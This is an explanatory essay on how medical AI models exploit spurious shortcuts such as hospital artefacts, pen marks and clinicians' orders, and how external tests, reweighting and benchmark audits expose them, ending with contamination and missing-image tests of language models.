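The network trained on images from both hospitals had a high AUC on its pooled test set, but within either hospital it did no better than the single-hospital networks. AUC measures how often a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. According to the labels, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. In about 73% of such pairs from the pooled set, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by knowing the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia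 rate, they got an AUC of 0.861.

The networks could have identified the hospital from the image. A separate network trained to do this was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). Metal tokens were strong clues, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source. Another network identified every time whether a Mount Sinai image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used different makes of X-ray machine, and that the system stored one department's images with the colours inverted.

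To test whether the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed mainly in each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
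| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital was correlated with pneumonia, the better the networks did on internal tests and, on the whole, the worse they did on the Indiana data. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed the correlation deliberately and the internal advantage came and went with it. It doesn't show which artefact the networks relied on, which could have been the tokens, the image processing or something else.

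The pooled score alone would have been weaker evidence, because the network trained only on Mount Sinai images also did better on the pooled set than within either hospital. That network may have responded to real differences in how ill the patients were.

The Indiana results are less precise than they look, because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in Indiana for the two single-hospital networks and described their performance as equivalent, but their reported intervals for the NIH network are compatible with a drop of about 0.11. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, 0.116, but also the highest AUC in Indiana, so a developer choosing between models should look at the external score as well as the size of the drop.

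The study also departed from the ideal design in ways that affect what one can learn from it. Zech and colleagues had no analysis plan in advance. They set the threshold separately on each test set so that the model would catch 95% of cases, so one can't tell from the reported sensitivities how a fixed threshold would have performed. Software labelled the NIH and Mount Sinai images from the radiologists' reports, while people labelled the Indiana images. The Mount Sinai software also counted a case as positive if the radiologist only raised the possibility. Calibration between hospitals was very poor, with a slope of 0.047 when the Mount Sinai network assessed NIH patients and 10.4 when the NIH network assessed Mount Sinai patients.

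### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, developers often took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their healthy ones from another, the same fault as in the pancreas archives. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined the effect of this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their networks did almost perfectly on internal tests but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

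The researchers then looked for the cause of the drop in performance. Heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. A generative network trained to make positive images look negative, or negative ones look positive, altered similar features. Swapping the markers between images also changed the classifier's output. The external test had revealed the drop, but these further checks were needed to link it to the markers.

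### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors recognise it early. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built the first version on records from three health organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

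In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

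The study did not trace this drop to a shortcut. Some of the drop came from the labels, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis that meant little to patients.

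Stronger evidence of a shortcut came three years later, in Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Doctors often order antibiotics or blood tests before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, and the model can see some of these orders. To find out how much this helped, the researchers scored the model on 77,582 stays at Michigan and progressively excluded later predictions:

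| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. If the model relies mostly on signs that a doctor is already worried, such as antibiotics, its alert comes too late to help. The link between antibiotics and sepsis is genuine, but it is still spurious by the definition used here because it doesn't hold when the warning would be useful.

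Another possible reason for the fall to 0.47 is that the earlier predictions were based on less information, which would make them harder for any model. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and published on its benefits for patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. Counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. This study defined sepsis differently from Kamran and colleagues, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest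 that a model that depends less on doctors' actions can still perform well when only early predictions are counted.

The result is encouraging, but the test wasn't purely external. Each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study doesn't show how the model would work without local fine-tuning. Doctors also received the model's alerts during the test. The alerts could have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the model was introduced, so the alerts are less likely to have had a large effect on which patients counted as having sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

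The test also shows why a threshold may not transfer between hospitals. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan and 25% at Emory had sepsis. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss far more cases than expected, or get far more alerts.

Hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to the 2026 study, which cites a 2025 article by Nong and colleagues. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the old version. The lowest figure matches Kamran and colleagues'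 result at their strictest cut-off, so the range reflects different ways of testing as well as different hospitals.

### A test plan for prostate biopsies

In these cases, researchers mostly worked out what had gone wrong after the model was finished. A plan made beforehand can deal with many of the same problems. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a plan for a system that detects and grades prostate cancer in scanned biopsy slides. Some hospitals and scanners handled more severe cases than others, so a model could learn to infer the grade from the look of a hospital's or scanner's slides. Pathologists also often mark cancer on the glass with a pen, and a model could learn to rely on those marks.

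| Problem | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The same patient appears in training and testing | Split by patient, and use slides without patient identifiers only for development |
| The laboratory or scanner predicts the grade | Sample the training slides so that it doesn't, and test on laboratories and scanners that are new to the model |
| Pen marks show where the cancer is | Hide the background, wash and rescan marked slides, or exclude them |
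| Pathologists grade differently | Have one lead pathologist regrade a sample of slides from nine of the datasets |
| Developers adjust the model to the test | Publish the analysis plan, lock the model, and only then open the test data |

Sampling the training slides this way has much the same effect as Zech and colleagues' balanced training set. The regrading addresses a problem that neither the pneumonia study nor the first sepsis study could resolve. If the model agrees poorly with a local pathologist but well with the lead pathologist on the same slides, the local grading probably explains the poor agreement.

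The plan classifies each test dataset by whether it shares a laboratory and scanner with the training data. Internal data share both, partly external data share only the scanner, and fully external data share neither. To isolate the scanner's effect, the researchers also planned to compare the system's grades for 287 slides that they had scanned on five machines. Differences between grades for the same slide can't come from the patient or the laboratory. The researchers published the plan in July 2024 and locked the model that August.

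The external tests were less strict in some ways than their labels suggest. A scanner counts as "new" if it is a different machine, even if it is the same model as one used in development. The slides from Aarhus in Denmark, for example, count as fully external, although they were scanned on the same Hamamatsu model as some of the Swedish development slides. Another fully external dataset came from Karolinska University Hospital, which had also supplied slides for comparing designs during development. For the largest dataset, the researchers excluded slides whose pen marks conflicted with the diagnosis. This is a reasonable way to remove clerical errors, but it also removes the slides that could show whether a model relies on the marks.

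Mulliqi and colleagues explain that their plan has no sample-size calculation because they want to estimate performance, not detect a particular difference, and because the number of archived slides is fixed. But two of the external datasets contain only 50 slides each. Even if all 50 showed cancer, an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system would also need to set a minimum acceptable performance.

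Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, have since tested the model on 10,366 biopsy samples from 14 Swedish regions, taken between 1998 and 2015. Several of them had also helped to develop it. They had a separate plan, fixed in advance, and one pathologist's grades served as the reference. To measure agreement, they used a weighted kappa:

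κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

O_ij is the number of samples that the model graded i and the pathologist graded j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Because the difference between the two grades is squared, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

The model correctly identified 96% to 97% of the cancerous samples and 92% to 93% of the benign ones. Kappa was 0.86 overall and between 0.79 and 0.92 in individual regions. It ranged from 0.83 for the oldest samples to 0.87 for the newest. Ji and colleagues also built two systems from general-purpose pathology models and trained them on the same grading data. Those systems performed steadily worse on older samples, which shows that the age of the slides affected performance, but it affected the prostate model less.

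Kappa was about 0.7 among cancerous samples alone. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes thousands of benign samples, which are easier to agree on, so comparing kappa between hospitals with different proportions of cancerous samples is risky. The model also overestimated the probability of cancer, although its grades don't depend on that probability.

The choice of patients also limits the result. Every patient had prostate cancer, so the benign samples came from men with cancer elsewhere in the prostate. Specificity may be different in men without the disease. In one of the two patient groups, only 290 of 3,420 men contributed usable scans. If the missing slides included those in the worst condition, the test would overstate the model's robustness to ageing.

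### When no outside hospital is available

A developer who has data from several hospitals but can't get any more can use *leave-one-site-out testing*. With five hospitals, it works like this:

1. Set one hospital aside.
2. Train a model on the other four, and use only those four to choose its settings and threshold.
3. Test it on the hospital set aside.
4. Repeat until each hospital has been the test hospital once.

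In each round, the model is trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, where having learned to tell the other four apart helps it little. Zech and colleagues ran the equivalent of one round with three hospitals when they trained a network on data from the NIH and Mount Sinai and tested it on data from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled internal test and 0.815 on the Indiana data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the same design to test networks on a kind of image absent from the training data.

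The developer should report each hospital's score separately. If the AUC is 0.90 at four hospitals and 0.60 at the fifth, the average of 0.84 hides the failure. Pooling the predictions from all five rounds and calculating one AUC would be worse, because it would again compare sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at another.

The procedure tests a method of building models. It produces five models, and the developer normally deploys a sixth, trained on all the data. The sixth will often be at least as good because it learns from more hospitals, but nobody has tested it on data from a hospital outside its training set. The hospitals may also be more alike than those that will eventually use the model, especially if they joined the same research project and followed the same protocol for taking and labelling images.

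Leave-one-site-out testing also fails if each hospital supplies only one label. With the two pancreas archives, holding out the healthy scans would leave only cancers to train on. If the developer changes the design after seeing the five scores and runs the procedure again, all five hospitals have become development data. A sixth hospital, even a small one, is therefore worth reserving for a single final test.

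## How much does a good result on external data prove?

If a model passes its one final test at a hospital that played no part in building it, that is better evidence than a good internal score. How much better depends on how the new hospital differs from the ones used to build the model.

### When the new hospital shares the artefact

The tag-only model's accuracy at a new hospital depends entirely on how that hospital uses its tags. The table compares this model with one that uses the lungs and correctly classifies 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy patients at every hospital. Each hospital tests equal numbers of sick and healthy patients.

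| Who has a tag at the new hospital | Tag-only model | Lung-reading model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of sick patients, 5% of healthy ones | 95% | 80% |
| 80% of sick patients, 20% of healthy ones | 80% | 80% |
| Half of each | 50% | 80% |
| 5% of sick patients, 95% of healthy ones | 5% | 80% |

The external test at the first hospital doesn't expose the shortcut, and a developer who used that test to choose between the two models would pick the wrong one. At the second hospital, the tag-only model loses 15 points but still ties with the lung-reading model.

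Some artefacts, such as chest drains, turn up at almost every hospital because they come from the way doctors treat patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain when they are X-rayed. A model that detects only drains catches 80% of cases, and it would do about as well at any hospital with similar habits. But it misses all 20 untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing at more hospitals wouldn't help much, so the developer has to score the untreated patients separately.

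### What else can lower a score?

A poor external result is also easy to misread, because accuracy can fall when only the proportion of sick patients changes. A model that correctly identifies 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones is 80% accurate where half the patients are sick, but 72% accurate where a tenth are.

Sensitivity doesn't depend on how many patients are sick, but it does depend on how sick they are. In this invented example, hospital A supplied the internal test and hospital B the external one:

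| Sick patients | Caught at A | Caught at B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 152 of 160 (95%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Early disease | 28 of 40 (70%) | 84 of 140 (60%) |
| All | 180 of 200 (90%) | 138 of 200 (69%) |

Sensitivity fell by 21 points, but B also has far more early cases, which are harder to detect. To find out how much this matters, the developer can reweight A's patients so that they have B's mix of stages:

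weight = share of the stage at B / share of the stage at A

Each advanced case at A gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, and each early case gets 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. A's reweighted sensitivity is 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 70% = 77.5%. The mix of stages therefore accounts for 12.5 of the 21 points and leaves 8.5 unexplained.

*Matching* serves the same purpose by selecting patients instead of weighting them. The developer could keep all 40 early cases from A and a random 17 of the advanced ones, which gives roughly B's mix but discards 143 patients.

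The remaining 8.5 points could come from a shortcut, but also from different labelling rules, worse images or chance. Chance alone could well explain them, because the reweighted figure depends heavily on only 40 early cases, which makes the 95% interval for the remainder about 12 points either way. To check the labels, the developer can have one doctor relabel a sample from both hospitals, as the prostate researchers did. To check the effect of image quality, the developer can degrade A's images to B's resolution and rerun the model on them.

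If someone has recorded the tags, the developer can reweight by tag as well. Suppose that at both hospitals the model catches far more tagged patients than untagged ones at the same stage of disease, and that fewer patients at B have tags. Reweighting by tag would then shrink the remaining gap. This explains the drop without excusing it, because a model has a good reason to do worse on early disease but no good reason to do worse on patients without a tag. (Tagged patients might still be sicker in some way that nobody recorded, so it would be worth editing the tags too.)

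Reweighting only works for characteristics that both datasets record, and only if the two populations overlap. The pancreas scans that Mahmood and colleagues used meet neither condition. The healthy patients in their development data were 46.8 years old on average and the external patients 63, but the archive of tumour scans didn't record ages, so nobody can adjust for age. Nobody can adjust for the timing of the contrast dye either, because the external scans began sooner after the injection than any of the development scans.

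### Do better models stay better?

Developers often choose the model with the best internal score and expect it to be the best elsewhere too. There is a lot of evidence for this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and scored each on held-out data from its own source and on data from a different one. On most pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a line:

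Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. R² measures the fit and is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | External data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A rebuilt version of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A rebuilt version of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
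| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size or settings, training it for longer or giving it more data mostly moved it along the line, not off it. Models on the line can still score lower on external data. If a were 1 and b were −0.5, a model that scored 90% internally would score 78% externally, and one that scored 95% would score 87%, so both would do worse but their ranking would stay the same.

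Some researchers took this pattern as a sign that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that it reflects the choice of external data instead. In the first table, for example, the tag-only model has the better internal score, 95% compared with 80%. At the first of the four hospitals it also has the better external score, so the line slopes upwards. At the third and fourth it has the worse external score, so the line slopes downwards. One would therefore expect an upward line if no model uses an artefact, but also if the models use one that the external data share.

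Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which testing a model on different data reveals that it relies on a spurious feature. They show that when these conditions hold, the upward line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still have that line, so a method can score well on them without being tested on the problem it is meant to solve. For future tests, they suggest looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

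Label errors can contribute to a downward line, so the line alone doesn't prove there is a shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments on coloured digits in which the spurious correlation was weaker in the external data. Models with better internal scores did better externally when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. On satellite images, the downward line appeared only when the labels were noisy and the networks trained long enough to fit them all, and stopping training earlier restored the upward line.

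### Patients for whom better models do worse

An upward line for a whole hospital can hide a downward one for some of its patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such patients with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and record their internal accuracy.
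2. Record which external examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which internal and external accuracy have the lowest possible correlation.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

Researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell images with any abnormality from images with none, then tested them on a fifth collection. Across all 71,433 external images, the correlation between the models' scores on the original collections and their scores on the external images was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60, while random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest.

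The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or below made up about half of a collection of online comments and 40% of the tissue images from one hospital, but only 6% of a set of drawings and photographs.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations don't quite support that. A correlation of −0.3 is weak enough that the best internal model could rank in the middle on the new data. The subsets can also contain many images that every model gets right. Adding such an image raises all the models' scores by a similar amount and barely changes the correlation. The number of patients for whom a model that is better on average does worse could therefore be much smaller than 55,000.

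It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from spurious correlations. The share of normal X-rays was almost the same in the subset as in the full collection (39% compared with 38%). If the effect arose because the better models call more people sick, which helps with sick patients and hurts with healthy ones, the subset should consist mostly of healthy patients. Wrong labels are harder to rule out. A model that reads a mislabelled X-ray correctly is counted as mistaken, so better models would do worse on such images. Salaudeen and colleagues respond that the images most models got wrong had a correlation near zero. That check rules out images that are hard for everyone, but not mislabelled images that only the better models "miss".

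Still, the search found real differences in the hospital's results that didn't show in the average. A hospital can't train 1,800 models, but it can report results separately by condition, equipment and treatment. The X-ray subset differed significantly from the whole collection in patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible, so it makes sense to break down results by these factors first.

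### One good model from an unreliable recipe

The tissue images in Camelyon17 were an exception to the linear relationship between internal and external accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained networks to recognise tumours in slides from several hospitals and tested them on another hospital's slides, which differed mainly in staining and imaging. Networks with 95% internal accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Neither averaging each design over ten training runs nor pre-training on photographs removed the variation. Strong random alterations to the training images reduced it considerably.

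Several rules can fit the training data, as they did for the stars and moons, and chance may determine which one a network learns. Attempts to correct a network have the same problem. On the ovarian follicle data in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, some corrected models did worse on the test set than the uncorrected network, although their validation scores were similar to those of models that did well. The model with the best validation score was still the best in that case, so selecting by validation score was of some use.

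A pass on external data applies only to the exact network that was tested. If the developer retrains it with the same code and data, the new version has to be tested too. To claim that the training procedure is safe, the developer would need to test many networks made with it. If ten out of ten pass, the procedure could still produce a network that fails about a quarter of the time (the upper 95% confidence limit is 26%). Getting that limit below 5% requires 59 passes in a row.

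### Corrections that work at one hospital

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang and colleagues investigated whether fairness corrections carry over to new hospitals. They trained many networks on several kinds of medical image, applied existing methods for removing demographic shortcuts, and compared error rates between groups of patients, using the rate of missed cases for most diseases. They then tested the chest X-ray networks on external data.

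The corrections narrowed the gaps between groups on the original data, but the networks that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on the new data. Networks that encoded less about patients' demographics tended to stay fairer, though a trend across many networks doesn't establish how any particular network behaves.

A fairness correction could fail to transfer to a new hospital. Suppose a model misses 20% of young patients with a disease and 10% of old ones, and the developer lowers the threshold for young patients until it misses 10% of both. That threshold suits the first hospital's mix of mild and severe cases. At a hospital where young patients arrive later and sicker, the model would miss a smaller share of young patients than of old ones, and it would give more healthy young people false alarms than equal miss rates require. A developer who corrects a model for fairness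 should therefore measure the gap in miss rates, as well as overall accuracy, at each new hospital.

### How a test set wears out

Choosing the best of several models on the external data inflates the result, and so does retesting one model after each revision. Suppose a model that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

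1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Successive versions usually make similar mistakes, so the real figure is probably lower. But developers also look at which patients the model got wrong and try to fix those cases. The model then gradually adapts to that hospital, including its artefacts, even if the developer never trains on its images. Mahmood and colleagues quote the US Food and Drug Administration's advice against reusing test data in this way, from its 2020 guidance on computer-aided diagnosis systems.

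Some evidence suggests that reusing a test set does less damage than one might fear. Researchers had tuned networks to the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years. If their gains had been mostly luck, the ranking of the models should have changed substantially on the rebuilt test sets, but it hardly changed, with R² values above 0.99. However, those test sets contain thousands of images, while an external medical test may include only 50 or 100 sick patients. Luck matters much more in a small test, so it is safer to record every use.

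### Why one test is never enough

A test measures how a model performs with particular patients, equipment and labels over a particular period, so being "validated" isn't a lasting property of a model, though people often use the word as if it were. The same model can perform well at one hospital and poorly at another, as the first Epic sepsis model did, or get worse at one hospital after a change of scanner. More external tests give a better idea of how much performance varies, but they can't establish that performance at the next hospital will fall within the range already seen.

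Since no model generalises to every dataset, someone has to decide which data to test it on. Bell and Wang cite a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, should define the tests. A hospital that wants to buy a model, for example, has an interest in testing it on data from its own patients.

Local tests have to continue after the model is in use. Suppose a hospital knows that its model catches 90% of cases, and each quarter it tests the model on 100 new patients who have the disease. It could investigate whenever the model catches fewer than 84 of them. If the model's true detection rate is still 90%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 2% of quarters, or roughly once every 12 years. If the rate has dropped to 80%, the hospital has about a four-in-five chance of noticing in the first quarter.

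Testing a model at a hospital only works if the hospital finds out who had the disease, including the patients the model missed. If doctors order further tests only for patients the model flags, the hospital may never discover the missed cases, and the model will look better than it is. Checking a random sample of unflagged patients would avoid this, though it's expensive for a rare disease.

A model can also do well locally by relying on a local artefact. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a clinical model that performed exceptionally well in its test environment because it relied completely on a spurious correlation there, and would have transferred very poorly. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could end up with one like this. The model's answers may be useful, at least on average, as long as the correlation holds.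 But if the ward stops using its tags, the model could suddenly fail, and a hospital that checks it quarterly would find out only after months of wrong answers. The hospital can reduce this risk by also testing the model before any change to its scanners, software or way of labelling images affects patients.

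## How do these checks work for language models?

Few tests of a large language model are certain to be external, because companies rarely disclose everything the model was trained on, and the data are so vast that an outsider can hardly ever rule out that they included a published test question. A hospital, by contrast, can usually find out which X-rays were used to train its own model. Language models' tasks are also open-ended. A diagnosis and a tag define four groups of X-rays, but there is no obvious list of groups for a model that answers questions about anything, and researchers often have to use another language model to judge the answers.

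Artefacts can enter at every stage of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which may include test questions and their answers. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, which may share an unintended tone or political slant. Many developers then train the model to write answers that get a high score from a *reward model*, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tended to choose the longer answer, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores.

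### When a test stops being external

*Contamination* is a form of leakage in which test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and said that it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 problems in the audit that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model's score could therefore depend partly on what it had memorized and on which correct solutions the tests rejected.

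A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, so new questions are the safest to test with. But once they are public, later models may be trained on them.

### New questions with old patterns

One way around this is to have a program write new questions as needed. CLADDER, released in 2023, does this for causal reasoning. It picks a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what) and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and calculates whether the right answer is yes or no. Current reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

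Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that a model can do this well by learning patterns in the program's questions. For example, many questions give the probability of an outcome without and with some treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers shouldn't be enough, because if doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often even though it helps. But in CLADDER's questions of this type, comparing the first two numbers almost always gives the right answer.

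Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It was right 87% of the time, about as often as current language models.

They also removed facts from the questions. Without the background conditions and the causal graph, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate. Accuracy fell further but was still 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

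When only one probability is missing, that last result is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. If 90% of patients recover with a drug, it's a good bet that fewer recover without it. If each probability is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, someone who bet this way would be right 75% of the time without having seen CLADDER. This doesn't explain why the models still did better than guessing when all the probabilities were missing.

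Tiny edits could also change the answer. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

On CounterBench, a similar benchmark made by other researchers, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance. Clarke and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models learned CLADDER's patterns. But their random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. If the language models had learned the same patterns as the forest, they should have done well too. They may rely on other patterns, but nobody has identified any.

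Newer models do better on CLADDER, probably because of contamination (training on copies of it), but they may also have become better at reasoning. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping such a generator private, or at least comparing every language model with a simple classifier trained on the public questions. That comparison is easy to make and would have exposed this problem in 2023.

### Medical questions without the image

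Another check removes evidence that a question is supposed to require. Gu, Fu and colleagues (*The Illusion of Readiness*, 2025) did this with six multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, JAMA and NEJM, each with a short case description and at least one image. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image.

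The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, first with the image and then without it. It leaves out DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly even with the images.

| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM questions that require the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
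| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

The JAMA results needn't indicate a shortcut, because clinicians judged that the text alone is enough to answer most of those questions. The results in the last column are harder to explain without a shortcut, because guessing among five options gives 20% and the text of these questions often contains little more than "What is the diagnosis?". GPT-4o scored so low because it usually refused to answer without the image, which is arguably the right response.

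As Gu and colleagues replaced more of the wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. The clue was therefore probably in the original wrong options. Question writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right answer may be the one with most in common with the rest. The models may also have memorised sets of options from the web.

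Two of their other tests are less convincing. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images by 5.7 points, which they attribute to the model relying on the answer's position. But shuffling also raised its accuracy with images by 4.6 points, which they say may be random variation. The drop amounts to ten questions and the rise to eight.

In the other test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions so that a formerly wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored at most 17%, so GPT-5 evidently used many of the new images, although Gu and colleagues conclude that models don't really integrate images with text. They also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

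Newer models also do well without images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates what they got from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing would be expected to score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 57%.

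Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This partial-input baseline shows that a model can predict many of the answers from the text alone, but it doesn't show that the multimodal models used the same clues.

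The instructions also affect the score. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in most categories than when they left out the image without saying so. A tester who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues removed from three benchmarks every question that any model they tested could answer without the image, which eliminated about three-quarters of each benchmark. On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than random guessing. The filter probably kept many questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, so these scores are a poor measure of how well a model can interpret an image. The researchers recommend using the scores only to compare models that were included in the filtering.

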